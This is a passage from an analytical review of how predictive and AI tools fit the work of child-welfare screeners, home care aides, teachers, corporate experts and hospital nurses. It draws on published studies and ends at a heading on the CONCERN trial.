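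Some evidence suggests that the tool helped. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers sent about 45 per cent of reports for investigation both before and after it was introduced, but afterwards they investigated more of the families with the highest scores and fewer of those with low and moderate scores. The share of investigations that led to a new case rose from 18 to 21 per cent, while the share that led to no services fell from 63 to 56 per cent. The rest involved families who already had an open case. The county therefore investigated about as much as before but found somewhat more families that caseworkers thought needed help. The study compared results over time without a control group, so other changes may have contributed.

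The county was also unusually open with outsiders, giving researchers the data on the tool's malfunction and letting them sit beside its staff. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models* (2019) collects an ethical analysis, the county's response to it and two outside evaluations, one of how the county introduced the tool and one of the tool's effects.

The ethicists, Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, approved of the tool largely because they considered it more accurate than any alternative. They found it hard to imagine an ethical objection to using the most accurate tool available. A screener could accept that principle and still object to the score, because the most accurate predictor of removal is not necessarily the best guide to whether a child is in danger today.

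Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford evaluated the tool's effects and found more mixed results. According to Cheng and colleagues' summary, accuracy improved for children whom workers screened in and may have fallen slightly for those they screened out. Racial disparity in screening decreased, but disparity in accuracy may have grown.

The county credits the tool with narrowing the gap between the rates at which it opens cases for Black and white children. This is hard to confirm from the screening data because every screener got the tool at once and other policies were changing too. In Stapleton and colleagues' new data, the screening gap barely changed, from 7.8 points before the tool to 7.1 points after it. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a child-protection algorithm, provides better support. It found that giving workers access to the score reduced racial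 disparities in investigations of low-risk children. Workers using a score can therefore produce smaller disparities even if the score alone would produce larger ones.

The Centre for Social Data Analytics, the developers' research centre, presents the tool as an example of human-centred design. Its paper *Using a Machine Learning Tool to Support High-Stakes Decisions in Child Protection* lists the agency's leadership among the reasons for the tool's success. The claim of human-centred design is hard to reconcile with the screeners' experience, unless the design centred mainly on the agency's leaders. The county consulted the community and commissioned an ethical review before the launch, but community members and ethicists would not necessarily know that a two-year prediction is hard to use during a call. The screeners did know, but they were not asked what the tool should predict.

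Allegheny County was still using the tool in October 2026, although critics who said it was biased against Black and disabled people had called for the county to abandon it. The county has also advised other governments considering similar programs. On its website, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes the score as an estimate of the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". But in the department's 2019 description of the tool, the score predicts that a child will later enter foster care, and another county page refers to "future involvement in child welfare". A screener who takes a 19 as a warning of harm has good reason to send someone to Daniel's house, but if she knows the score predicts foster care, she can ask what might lead to that and whether a visit this week would help.

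## Tools for home care aides and schoolteachers

Home health aides help old and disabled people wash, dress, eat and take their medicines at home. In the United States, nine in ten are women, more than half are people of colour, and the median wage was $13.02 an hour when Ming, Kuo and colleagues described their work in *I Go Beyond and Beyond* (2023). Kawakami and colleagues argue that such low standing makes a worker's skill easier to misjudge, which leads to bad tools. They make the same argument about schoolteachers, who need a university education and a licence but earn less than people with similar schooling in other fields.

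People can think poorly of aides without that being the reason for the aides' bad software, so the two claims need separate evidence.

### What aides notice and how others see them

An aide works from a care plan, a list of tasks drawn up by the client's doctors and nurses. One agency's sample plan includes a sponge bath, an oral temperature reading, meal preparation, medicine reminders and grocery shopping. The aide reports each finished task on paper, by entering a code over the phone, or in an app.

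Ming and colleagues interviewed 13 aides in New York City by phone in 2021 and asked what they did that was not on the plan. One had noticed a sharp drop in a client's vital signs that meant the client's medicine had to change. Another left notes on the fridge for the aides on other shifts. A third kept her own records of her clients' condition, and doctors and her supervisor later asked her for information from those records. When a client fell on her face, the aide applied a cold compress before her agency reached her to suggest it.

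Some of this work breaks the rules. One aide had a blind client who could not read her own blood pressure. The doctor needed the readings, but the aide was not supposed to take them. If an app has no field for blood pressure, this part of the aide's work stays hidden, but recording it could get the aide into trouble. Ming and colleagues mention a classification of nursing work that made some invisible tasks visible, which also made them easier to curtail or control.

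The interviews show that the checklist leaves out skilled work, but not how often aides catch or miss a dangerous change, since nobody observed them on the job. The aides' employers knew little about their work either. A trainer at one agency admitted to the aides, "I don't really know what you guys do."

In *Who Will Care for Us?* (2017), the labour economist Paul Osterman reports similar ignorance among federal officials. None of the senior officials he interviewed at the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, or the health staff he interviewed in the White House budget office, had any idea how home care is delivered. A doctor who ran a programme to expand the role of aides pictured the aide as a "good grandmother". Some states forbid aides to put in a client's eye drops and allow them only to guide the client's hand. When Osterman criticised this rule, an expert on health care delivery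 wondered whether an aide might use the cat's eye drops by mistake.

Osterman wants aides to do more clinical work and chose remarks that help his case, so those remarks are weak evidence of how common such views are. Caution about aides can also be reasonable, because their training is often short. One of the New York aides wasn't sure that she was measuring vital signs correctly. But Osterman points out that family members, who may have had no training, face no such limits. The eye-drop rule is therefore hard to justify on the basis of training.

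### Apps, sensors and robots in the home

Osterman's examples come from doctors, officials and executives, so the tools are a better guide to what developers have done. For *Understanding the Technological Landscape of Home Health Aides*, Kuo, Cho and colleagues (2022) searched medical databases up to October 2020 and found, among 8,643 records, nine studies of technology that aides would use in clients' homes. In seven, aides were only one of several groups of users. Only one system, a Japanese phone program for writing care reports, was exclusively for aides. None of the nine papers discussed a close study of aides' needs and routines before the tool was built, and none followed its long-term effects.

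Kuo and colleagues also classified 48 phone apps for aides by their descriptions in the app stores. Of these, 25 only monitored the aide, 4 only supported her, and 19 did both. Although 29 of the apps verified the aide's visits electronically, only 6 gave her information about the patient.

Many more products are now on sale. The National Council on Aging's *A New Era of Care* (2026) matches AI tools to 40 duties of aides and agencies, but finds very few rigorous, independent evaluations. It predicts that fall-detection sensors will let aides concentrate on moving the client safely.

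Aides themselves expected extra work. For *We Are the Dirty Hands*, Green, Ruth and colleagues (2026) held workshops with 18 home aides and 6 nursing assistants from care facilities, and asked them to imagine a home with sensors, a voice assistant and an app for the caregiver. In a short film introducing the idea, an aide is doing the laundry when the app warns her that Mr. Jones is more likely to fall. She has to talk him into a balance exercise and do it with him, which adds to her work because the laundry still has to be done.

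The participants thought they would have to learn the system, explain it to clients and deal with those who distrusted it. One aide had already taken the blame when a heated toilet burned a client, because nobody had taught her the controls. A nursing assistant remembered an earlier system that required 50 answers for each patient. The participants' expectations are forecasts about a product that does not exist, and the researchers had urged them to think about the effects on themselves. The researchers had good reason to, because aides and teachers in design sessions tend to talk about what clients or pupils need and leave out their own needs unless someone prompts them, as Kawakami and colleagues note. A developer who only asks aides what would help could end up building another tool for clients.

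*Caregivers' use of robots and their effect on work environment*, a 2022 review of 27 papers cited by Kawakami and colleagues, found mixed results. Care robots "seldom work as a shortcut to increased efficiency", because staff have to operate and maintain them. A lifting robot might take as long as an aide does and still be worth buying because it spares her back. But an agency that bought it to save staff time would be disappointed, particularly if the aide normally calmed the client and looked for new bruises while lifting.

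Agencies also use software to match aides with clients, based on availability, qualifications and the client's needs. Solano-Kamaiko, Tan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 home care workers, agency staff and worker advocates, and found that the workers did not know AI was already doing this. Participants feared that workers would have to answer for the AI's mistakes and prove it wrong. According to Kawakami and colleagues' summary, aides also objected that matching algorithms ignore personality, compassion and empathy, and that the software could take away what little contact they had with their agency.

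Such a match can fail even when the aide is qualified and available. An on-call aide in New York said some clients would not let her shower them because she was a stranger. A developer could partly address this by recording which aides each client has accepted before. But the objections don't show that the software makes worse matches than a human coordinator. The New York aides already complained that their agencies didn't answer the phone, and one suspected her agency of withholding what it knew about a client. An agency could compare the two methods by counting how often aides or clients ask for a change under each.

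### Pupils at their own pace and a class that stays together

Tutoring software lets each pupil move on after mastering a topic. Suppose a mathematics unit has twelve topics, and the quickest pupil masters one a day while the slowest needs three days for each. After twelve days, the quickest has finished the unit and the slowest has finished four topics. If the teacher had planned a class discussion of the sixth topic, some pupils finished it days ago and others have not reached it. She can hold back the quick ones, push the slow ones ahead before they are ready, or drop the discussion.

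Kawakami and colleagues describe two observational studies that found this conflict among mathematics teachers using AI tutoring systems in their classrooms. Kenneth Holstein, Bruce McLaren and Vincent Aleven published the first in 2017, and Utterberg Modén and colleagues published the second in 2021. The teachers had to keep their pupils roughly together so that they could discuss the material and learn from one another, but the software widened the gaps between them. Teachers struggled with this and other contradictions in the design, and eventually abandoned the software. Holstein also co-wrote the paper on devalued work, so his study isn't independent support for its argument.

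Observation was a good method because a trial that only tested pupils' mathematics would have missed the teachers' extra work. But observation can't show whether the teachers were right to want the class together. A pupil who has not understood fractions may gain little from a discussion of equations, and a teacher may keep to a common schedule mainly because the school requires it. But if pupils learn from explaining their reasoning to each other, the software removed part of the teaching. A school could test this by giving the same software to two sets of classes, only one of which has a common schedule, and measuring what pupils learn and how teachers spend their time.

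The teachers in the two classroom studies gave up on the software after trying to make it work, so lack of interest is a poor explanation. Many commentators blame teachers when classroom technology goes unused. Kawakami and colleagues quote Selwyn's *Education and Technology* (2016), which describes a habit of dismissing teachers as "too old, disinterested, or incompetent" to use it, though that description no doubt fits some teachers.

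Some researchers have since built tools to support the teacher. Holstein, McLaren and Aleven developed one that shows teachers how pupils are doing as the pupils use tutoring software, and reported in 2018 that pupils learned more when teachers used it. This is evidence for complementarity, in which worker and tool together do better than either alone. *Teacher-Authored Prompts for Configuring Student-AI Dialogue* (2026) draws on this line of work to argue that complementarity depends on teachers being able to see what is happening and intervene.

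In that project, schoolteachers write the instructions that govern how an AI talks to their pupils. A teacher could tell it to keep everyone on the sixth topic and give the quick pupils harder problems instead of the next topic. *ClassAid* (2026), a system for programming classes, lets instructors change their strategy and the feedback pupils get during an activity. *Balancing Teacher and Student Agency* (2026) is about a tool for pairing students during a lesson, which teachers could use to bring pupils back together after they have worked alone.

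These designs account for the teacher's need to manage a whole class, but every new control gives the teacher one more thing to attend to in a busy room. *Teacher-Authored Prompts* acknowledges that classroom technology can add to a teacher's load in this way. Good prototypes may also never reach many classrooms. Kawakami and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Holmes, which found that AI for teachers, as opposed to AI for pupils, had mostly stayed in research projects. Companies sell to schools and districts, and teachers may have little say in what they buy.

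### Status and the rival explanations

Kawakami and colleagues trace the difference between doctors and aides to whether they can ignore a bad tool. Hospitals and researchers spent millions of dollars on decision-support programs that doctors ignored, so developers who wanted people to use their next program had a reason to find out what doctors needed. An aide who ignores the app that records her hours may not get paid, so its developer never gets the same warning that the app is bad.

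The sequence of events in medicine fits this account, and so does the absence of aides from the design of their own tools. But developers learned little from refusal alone. Forsythe found that the builders of medical expert systems blamed doctors for not using them, just as others later blamed teachers. Clinicians were also given a badly designed sepsis alert despite their high status. The mathematics teachers abandoned their software, which by this argument should have prompted developers to consult them. Kawakami and colleagues reply that when lower-status workers refuse a tool, developers and school districts can blame the workers instead of changing the design. That may be true, but a simpler reason is that the district is the customer, so the seller loses no money at first when a teacher stops using software the district has already paid for.

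Who buys the product could explain much of the pattern in home care too. *Technology & the Dynamics of Care for Older People* (Fetterolf, Elder and colleagues, 2025) lists worried families, understaffed care homes and companies hoping to profit as those to whom care technology appeals, but does not list aides. According to Ming and colleagues, the aides' reporting tools mainly help their agencies show compliance. An agency that needs to show compliance will buy an app that verifies visits, even if it thinks highly of its aides. CARE's *Experiences of Digital Technology for Home Support Workers* (2023), a report from New Zealand, links workers' lack of a voice in technology to a system in which the public pays for care and private firms deliver it.

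Budgets can also discourage states from buying tools for aides. Medicaid, the main payer for long-term care in the United States, is partly funded by the states, while Medicare is entirely federal. Suppose a tool helps aides spot heart failure early, and fewer clients end up in hospital. The state would pay for the tool, but Osterman explains that much of the saving would go to Medicare. The state could therefore refuse to buy it even if its officials were convinced that aides would use it well. Nurses also tend to oppose any expansion of what aides may do, and there is little market for software that supports tasks the law forbids aides to do.

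Technical difficulty explains the robots better than the apps. A machine that bathes a frail person has to touch her safely, which is much harder than analysing an X-ray. But showing an aide her client's recent history is not obviously harder than tracking the aide's location, and far fewer apps showed the history. This suggests that the apps reflected the buyers' priorities or their opinion of aides.

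These causes are hard to separate because low status probably affects the budgets too. In MIT Sloan's *How better trained home care workers could save the US billions*, an interview about his book, Osterman attributes much of the disrespect for aides to the job's status and the hierarchy of medicine. He says that attitudes towards the women, immigrants and people of colour who do the work also hold back reform, and lists payers' lack of knowledge and competition from nurses as further barriers.

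Green and colleagues' workshops allow a small comparison between home aides and nursing assistants, who had more formal training and workplace protection. The nursing assistants worried less about losing their jobs to the system, but both groups expected extra work. Status was not the only difference between the groups, since the nursing assistants also worked in facilities with strict privacy rules and other staff close by.

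An experiment could isolate the effect of status on developers' beliefs. Researchers would give developers the same account of a worker who notices a change in a client and adjusts the care. They would tell half the developers that she is a nurse and the other half that she is an aide, then ask how much of her work software could do. Since the work is identical, a consistent difference between the two groups' answers would come from the job title.

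Researchers could test whether buying power matters more by comparing ordinary agencies with cooperatives that aides own, such as Cooperative Home Care Associates in New York. The work and the public's regard for it are the same in both, and much of the money comes from the same programmes, but aides in the cooperatives should have more say over what the organisation buys. If the cooperatives choose apps that tell aides more about their clients, the usual apps probably reflect who is buying. If the cooperatives use the same apps as other agencies, the payers' rules or a lack of better apps on the market would be a more likely explanation.

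## Company projects in sales, hiring and fashion

Home care aides and teachers seldom meet the people who design their software. In large companies, developers often work for the same employer as the domain experts, and sometimes in the same building, so they can ask the experts how they do their work. Many of the tools these developers build still go unused.

Experts may leave a tool unused because the developers don't know the work, because the experts are keeping something back, or because both sides understand the work but want different things. These causes are hard to tell apart from outside. Suppose a bank's loan officers ignore a program that flags applications for rejection. The developers may not have known that an officer phones the applicant's employer before deciding. The officers may never have mentioned that they go easy on old customers, because the bank forbids it. Or everyone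 may know all this, but the bank wants fewer bad loans and pays its officers for every loan they make. A better interview would bring out the phone calls but probably not the favours to old customers, and it could not change how the bank pays its staff.

### Scientists who could not start the software

In *It is there, and you need it*, Simkute, Luger and colleagues (2024) describe a natural-science research centre that collects more data than its scientists can process by hand. An in-house team builds AI software to analyse the data, but take-up is low. The researchers interviewed five people on the AI side, including the team's leader, and five scientists working on their doctorates.

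The developers assumed that scientists could install the software and run it by typing commands on the command line. Every scientist who demonstrated the software struggled with this. One had a lot of data waiting and had not been able to get anything out of it. The developers had overrated the scientists' computer skills, which had little to do with their scientific expertise. When designers misjudge workers' skill, they usually underrate it. One developer partly recognized the mistake, saying, "you assume a certain background, but you are probably often not right."

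The developers also expected anyone who had trouble to ask for help. But one scientist said that pride made it hard to admit not understanding something so basic. The developers therefore heard few complaints, and one of them said it was up to the users to get in touch. They would have learned more from watching someone install the program for an hour than from waiting for questions.

The team's presentations did not help because they explained what the software did, not what a scientist could do with it. When the team ran the software on data scientists were already working with, they wondered why nobody had told them about it before. On another project, chemists and developers met weekly and took about three months to understand each other.

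Five doctoral students can't represent a whole research centre, and senior scientists may have other reasons for avoiding the software. The developers also had a grievance, since they had to learn biology while nobody expected the biologists to learn computing. But much of the trouble came from the developers not knowing their users, which is the easiest of the three causes to fix.

### Recruiters' judgement in a hiring model

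Developers sometimes decide that they don't need to understand the work their tool is meant to do. In hiring, there is a reasonable case for keeping recruiters out of a model's development, because a recruiter may have prejudices and a model that learned from her decisions would repeat them. Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman spent two years studying developers who tried this at a large international organisation. *When the Machine Meets the Expert* (2021) reports that the original goal was to get the experts "out the loop".

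The hiring tool compared each candidate with employees who had succeeded at the company. It coloured a candidate's record green if the match was 72 per cent or higher and orange if it was lower, according to *AI on the Front Lines*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review.

The developers gave up their goal gradually. As they and the recruiters worked closely with the model, both groups began to question how they arrived at their own knowledge. The developers then alternated between removing the recruiters' expertise from the system and restoring it. The two groups eventually settled on what van den Broek and colleagues call a hybrid practice, which relied on both the model and the recruiters.

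A model like this needs human judgement. Someone has to decide which employees succeeded and choose the cut-off. If success means staying for three years, a brilliant recruit whom a competitor poached after two counts as a failure. If it means high ratings from a manager, the model learns what managers like. Recruiters' past choices also shape the data, because the people they turned away never had the chance to become successful employees. If the project leaves out recruiters, those choices will still affect the model, but nobody will be there to explain them.

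The recruiters could not have explained everything at the start either, because some of their views formed during the project. In an earlier paper, *Hiring Algorithms* (2019), the same researchers argue that AI shapes what people come to regard as ethical, rather than simply improving or degrading ethical values. If so, a developer who asks recruiters in the first week what a fair decision is may get a different answer a year later. Developers of such a tool have to keep eliciting recruiters' views for as long as they are building it, with a working version for people to argue about.

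After bringing expertise back into the model, the developers later added a button that filtered out everyone with a lower predicted chance of success, so some candidates could be excluded without a recruiter considering them. The ethnography is good evidence of why the developers changed their approach, but it cannot show whether the company hired better people as a result.

### Account managers who pretended to comply

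*Playing the Numbers Game* (Pachidi, Huysman and Berends, 2016) describes the work of about 100 account managers at a large telecommunications company, who sold services to other businesses. The two-year study included 77 interviews and 85 hours of observation. Some managers each looked after 15 to 20 large customers, while others worked in pairs that shared 250 to 300 smaller ones.

They called much of this work "farming". A manager took her contacts to lunch or a football match, kept up with their families and learned about their plans. She might hear about a customer's planned new office months before the customer ordered phone lines for it. She would also know whom to call, and the customer would probably take her call.

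The company then brought in data scientists, who built a model to find sales opportunities in large sets of historical data. They were unfamiliar with the sales process, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Wrenching changes* (2020). Pachidi and Huysman (2018) note in *Organizational intelligence in the digital age* that their algorithms often failed to capture the personal relationship between manager and customer. Blomberg (2018) describes a similar gap in a sales project at another firm. The chance of selling more to a client might depend on the client's relationship with the seller or on recent talks with competitors, neither of which was readily available as data.

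The data scientists were promoting a way of selling in which predictions would replace personal contact. Pachidi told Cambridge Judge Business School in 2016 that the data scientists and the managers had fundamentally different views of what kind of knowledge matters and how to get it.

The managers deliberately kept some of what they knew out of the records. The company's customer database showed every large deal to sales managers and to specialists looking for a bonus, who would then start phoning. One manager said he would enter a lead worth one million as 100,000, and nobody would ask about it. The database forecast revenue by counting a lead at 40 per cent of its value, so this deal would add 40,000 to the forecast instead of 400,000. The company also wanted a lead for every type of product with every customer. Managers who saw no chance of a sale entered a lead for one euro, which took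 them off the list of gaps. Many managers kept the real figures in private spreadsheets.

They were hiding these deals from colleagues and bosses, not from the data scientists in particular. But a model trained on the recorded leads would have learned from figures meant to mislead head office. Invoices and signed contracts were much harder to fake, so the damage would depend on which records the model used.

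The account managers dealt with the model in the same spirit. *Make Way for the Algorithms* (2021), by Pachidi and three colleagues, describes how they pretended to comply while avoiding any real change, presumably hoping the trend would pass. The data scientists hid how little the managers used the model and announced that it was a great success. Staff appeared to be using the new method and the data scientists vouched for it, so senior management adopted it fully, and the account managers eventually lost their jobs.

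Nobody had established that using the model led to more sales than the managers' own methods. The study warns about radical changes made "without any real evidence" that the new methods work better. Such evidence is not especially hard to get. At a manufacturing company in the *AI on the Front Lines* article, the team compared the share of the tool's leads that became customers with the share from the usual sales process. The account managers at the telecommunications company gave up the chance for a similar test by pretending to use the model. The results might have helped their case or shown that the lunches were a waste of money.

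All of this comes from one sales department. Pachidi's doctoral thesis, *Crunching the numbers* (2016), covers the same department, so the several publications on it amount to a single case. It is the clearest example here of experts who would not reveal what they knew, though the data scientists' ignorance of selling made things worse, and the managers also had their own reasons to prefer the old way.

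The account managers' silence was a different problem from the one that builders of expert systems faced in the 1980s, when specialists often could not put their knowledge into words. The account managers freely described the one-euro leads to visiting researchers, who had no say over their bonuses. A developer who suspects that experts are holding back could ask someone outside the chain of command to do the interviews, and keep the answers out of performance reviews. Pressing the experts harder is unlikely to work while an honest answer costs them money.

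### Two projects at one fashion company

For *Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority*, Narayanan, Vendraminelli and Karunakaran followed the AI developers at a multinational fashion company, which they call Weave, from October 2019 to December 2023. The developers reported directly to the chief operating officer but could not give orders to the departments they were supposed to help. They got all the cooperation they needed on one project but very little on the next.

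The successful project concerned allocation at Weave, which every week divided about 5,000 products among some 180 North American stores. Ten employees called allocators decided how many of each product a store should get. Their software forecast each store's sales and recommended dividing the stock in proportion, so a store expected to make 20 per cent of a product's sales would get 20 per cent of the stock. The allocators often overrode its recommendations.

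The developers lacked authority over the allocators, so they went to the head of supply chain, who introduced them to the head of allocators. He or she emailed all ten allocators and told them to offer times for interviews. After that the allocators needed little persuading. Allocation was nearly their whole job, so they cared what the tool would be like and kept asking about its progress. They also agreed with one another, so a few good informants were enough.

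When a developer asked one allocator how he decided to override a forecast, he said it was hard to explain: "It's a feeling you get after doing this for a while." That answer would not have helped an interviewer who wanted rules, but the developers didn't need to reproduce the feeling. They had learned that allocators overrode the software because its forecasts were poor, and machine learning is good at forecasting.

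The old program predicted sales from a weighted average of sales in past periods. The developers replaced it with a recurrent neural network, a model that processes a series of figures in order and can learn more complicated patterns. They left the screen as it was, so allocators saw better forecasts in the usual place. Allocation decisions improved in a trial with a small group in the summer of 2021, and by early 2022 all the allocators had the new forecasts.

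The other project began in July 2021. Weave wanted its stores to sell more for each dollar of wages, and the same developers went first to the retail finance managers, who sat in the same office. Finance had noticed that stores with similar sales had different payroll costs, and attributed this to a lack of skill among store managers. The developers had no better information, so they adopted this theory and set out to improve how store managers scheduled staff.

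About 180 store managers worked under 36 district managers, with regional managers above them, and nobody could introduce the developers to them all. The developers picked nine stores and eventually spoke to five of the managers. On one visit they waited for half an hour and then saw only an assistant, because the manager was busy with the window displays. Scheduling was a minor chore for the managers, who also had to deal with customers, deliveries and their own bosses.

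The developers' findings cast doubt on finance's theory. Small stores had so few staff that there was little to decide. Some stores sold in bulk to traders who needed no help. Managers also gave their most experienced full-time staff 40 hours every week, although the contract allowed as few as 30, because cutting their hours would hurt morale. The extra hours cost money, but a manager who relies on these people to run the shop may have good reason to pay for them.

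Finance already had a spreadsheet that limited each store's hours by holding wages to a fixed percentage of sales. If a store expects to sell $100,000 of clothes in a week, the limit is 5 per cent and staff earn $20 an hour, the store can spend $5,000 on wages, or 250 hours. A manager who wants 300 hours can make them fit the limit by entering expected sales of $120,000. One manager admitted to adjusting a made-up number until the spreadsheet showed 5 per cent, and another had scheduled 2,116 hours in a week when the limit was 1,814.

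The developers also spotted a flaw in the measure, which is that sales depend on how many staff are there to serve customers. If the manager in the example schedules only 200 hours and impatient customers leave, sales might fall by a fifth, to $80,000. Wages would be $4,000, which is still 5 per cent of sales, so the store's score would not change.

After nearly a year of interviews, the developers understood fairly well what each group wanted. Finance wanted to control wages, district managers wanted enough staff on the floor when customers were likely to come in, and store managers wanted to keep their best people happy. The developers thought only store managers would accept morale as a goal, and they doubted that better forecasts of customer numbers would change anyone's schedule. Under pressure to deliver something, they chose finance's measure, mainly because finance had been the most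 helpful. They tried the tool in twenty stores, where managers largely ignored it and neither sales nor costs changed. Most of the developers had expected this. Weave scrapped the tool in November 2023 and began looking for one to buy.

Narayanan and colleagues conclude that elicitation works when one group clearly controls a task, the task is central to its job and its members do it in much the same way. Two projects aren't enough to establish how much each condition matters, and these two also differed in other ways, since the allocators already had a forecasting program that needed only a better model. But the developers' inexperience doesn't explain the failure, because they had already succeeded with the same methods.

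Narayanan and colleagues suggest giving developers some formal authority, or appointing go-betweens who have it. Either change would have got the developers into the stores sooner, and they might have dropped finance's theory in weeks. But they still would not have known whether a schedule should serve the payroll, the customers or the staff. The developers did not know the work when the project began, but by the end three groups also disagreed about the project's purpose. At that point Weave needed a senior manager to choose among the goals, because more interviews could only have produced a more detailed account of the disagreement.

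The allocators' openness worked against them. One had told the developers, "If you had perfect [sales forecasts], you wouldn't need us anymore", and added that the company didn't have them. By December 2023 Weave employed about half as many allocators as before. The new forecasts seemed to need much less correction than the allocators had imagined, so their belief that the work was "not just about the data" was at least partly wrong. The trial is better evidence of this than the allocators' acceptance of the forecasts, which does not prove it. In another study Vendraminelli worked on, at a large fashion company, staff took advice more readily from a model whose workings they could not interpret, according to MIT Sloan.

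The account managers concealed their work and lost their jobs, but many of the allocators' jobs also disappeared, even though the allocators had explained their work. Experts elsewhere could conclude that being open won't protect them. A company that wants candid answers from its experts should probably tell them beforehand what will happen to their jobs if the tool succeeds.

### One department's tool and another's extra work

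The leaders of the intensive care unit at Duke University Hospital asked for a tool to prevent overcrowding. Research had shown that patients with a certain type of heart attack did not need intensive care, and the tool was meant to help emergency doctors identify them and send them elsewhere. The project team, which included cardiologists, spent a year on the tool, but it failed within three weeks of its launch.

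*AI on the Front Lines*, which draws on observation of 15 AI projects at Duke over five years, attributes the failure mainly to the tool benefiting the intensive care unit rather than the emergency doctors who had to use it. The intensive care unit would get fewer patients, while the emergency doctors had to enter data in a separate system during a busy shift. Managers and intensive care staff could also see whether a doctor had followed the recommendation. One emergency doctor said, "We don't need a tool to tell us how to do our job."

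The doctors felt that the outsiders who had built the tool knew little about how an emergency room runs. They may have been right, since a team that had watched a few shifts would surely have reconsidered the separate system. But even if the team had understood emergency medicine perfectly, the doctors would still have had no reason to do extra work for another department. If the research was sound, their refusal left some patients in intensive care beds they did not need.

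When cardiologists later wanted a tool to find patients with low-risk blood clots in the lungs, who could be treated without a hospital stay, the team straight away asked the emergency doctors what made these patients difficult. It learned that the hard part was discharging them quickly and making sure they got follow-up care, so it worked on making appointments easier to get. Hospital leaders also began to measure emergency doctors on how well they handled such patients.

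A tool for chronic kidney disease raised the same problem, because kidney specialists would benefit most but family doctors got the alerts. The team had the specialists help clean the data. Duke also created a post for a clinician who checked each alert against the patient's records and passed on only the convincing ones. This clinician covered more than 50,000 patients, whose doctors were already getting too many alerts from other programs.

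Interviews mattered in these projects too, but they were partly about the terms on which people would cooperate. A developer who asks a doctor "How do you decide?" learns about the work. To find out why she might refuse a tool that gets the work right, he has to ask what she would lose by using it and what she would want in return. Often he can't provide what she wants, because the sponsor does not set her targets or pay.

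The MIT Sloan Management Review article concentrates on tools that Duke managed to introduce, so it can't show how often the same measures fail. It also treats user acceptance as the goal, which can conflict with the tool's purpose. At one retailer, developers built a program to advise fashion buyers on what to order, where a wrong choice means missed sales or unsold jeans. The buyers regarded this decision as the core of their job and rejected the program. The developers then made a tool that helped other staff decide when to cut the price of clothes that weren't selling. Staff used that tool, although it was worth much less to the company. The buyers continued to decide what to order, and no one had established whether they were good at it.

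## A hospital warning system built on nurses' concern

A nurse often senses that a patient is getting worse before his heart rate, blood pressure or other vital signs show it. She may notice that he has turned a little pale or is slower to answer. Much of this knowledge is tacit, so she may struggle to explain what bothers her, and a busy doctor may want a better reason to come. Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015) reviewed research on such worry in *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, and thought that accepting it as a reason to call for urgent help would let nurses act on it sooner.

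The CONCERN Early Warning System gives doctors a sign of this worry without asking the nurse to explain it. (The name stands for Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs, or registered nurses.) Its developers relied on the observation that a worried nurse checks on the patient more often and writes more down. Sarah Rossetti and Kenrick Cato, who lead the project, are both registered nurses, so they were well placed to know this.

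### From extra checks to a coloured dot

Rossetti first looked for the habit in old records. Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)*, the project's website, summarises two early studies. The first covered 201 patients who had had a cardiac arrest. They were more likely to die before discharge if nurses had added three or more optional comments to their charts. In the second, patients who died had 6 to 10 more vital signs on their charts over 48 hours than patients who survived. But the first study also found that patients in intensive care were more likely to survive a cardiac arrest if nurses had charted vital signs more often than the required once an hour, so frequent checks may protect patients as well as being a sign of danger.

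The developers then built a model from the records of about 312,000 patients at two academic medical centres. Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues (2021) list its inputs in *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*. The model counts how often nurses record each vital sign, regardless of whether the reading is high or low. It also counts comments, notes, as-needed medicines that nurses gave and scheduled medicines they withheld. It separates entries made at usual times from those made at unusual times. Other inputs show whether the notes mention topics such as chest pain or an abnormal mental state.

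Nurses had to explain what some of these counts mean. Breathing rate is the only vital sign that staff still measure by hand in patients who are not on a ventilator, so an extra entry means that someone chose to stand at the bedside and count breaths. A comment beside an oxygen reading typically means that the nurse keeps adjusting the patient's extra oxygen to maintain a normal reading, so a doctor who looked only at the number would think the patient was fine.

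Suppose a ward requires vital signs every four hours, and a nurse records a patient's vital signs at midnight. She is worried by how he looks, so she counts his breathing again at 1.15, 2.00 and 2.40, turns up his oxygen twice and adds a comment. All the readings are normal. The Modified Early Warning Score, a common method that adds up points for abnormal readings, gives him zero. CONCERN raises his risk score because the nurse recorded three breathing rates at unusual times and added a comment.

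The model is a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. The developers set the weights by comparing the charts of patients who later deteriorated with those of patients who did not. More complicated models were available, but clinicians in focus groups wanted one that could be explained, according to the plan for a later trial, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021).

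Every hour the program recalculates the score from the previous 12 hours of charting. It shows the result as a green, yellow or red dot in the list of patients that doctors and nurses already use. Clicking the dot opens the reasons for the score and a graph of the past three days. A red dot means the patient is probably deteriorating already, and staff will often know it. The developers expected yellow to be more useful because staff still have time to prevent the decline.

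In past records, a red dot 48 hours before an emergency was about as informative as a high score on older methods six hours before one. The claim that CONCERN gives 42 hours' more warning comes from this comparison. It does not mean that CONCERN flagged the typical patient 42 hours earlier.

The comparison may also make the system look better than it is. The developers counted two events as emergencies: unplanned moves to intensive care and calls to the rapid response team, a group of specialists who come to the bedside. A worried nurse may make that call herself, so the model could be partly predicting her decision to call.

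A study that counted only deaths and cardiac arrests largely avoids this problem. In *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026) used records from intensive care units at 208 American hospitals. They made each prediction 12 hours before the patient died, had a cardiac arrest or went home.

| Information used | Deteriorating patients caught | Warnings that were right |
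|---|---:|---:|
| Modified Early Warning Score | 24% | 12% |
| How often nurses charted | 23% | 19% |
| Both | 28% | 26% |

Charting frequency alone predicted deterioration about as well as the readings themselves. Combining the two cut false warnings from about seven to about three for each correct one, but the combined model still missed 72 per cent of the patients who deteriorated. This model was simpler than CONCERN because the records lacked the time of day. The project's website calls an earlier analysis of the same data "external and independent", but Rossetti and Cato co-authored both studies.

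### The trial in four hospitals

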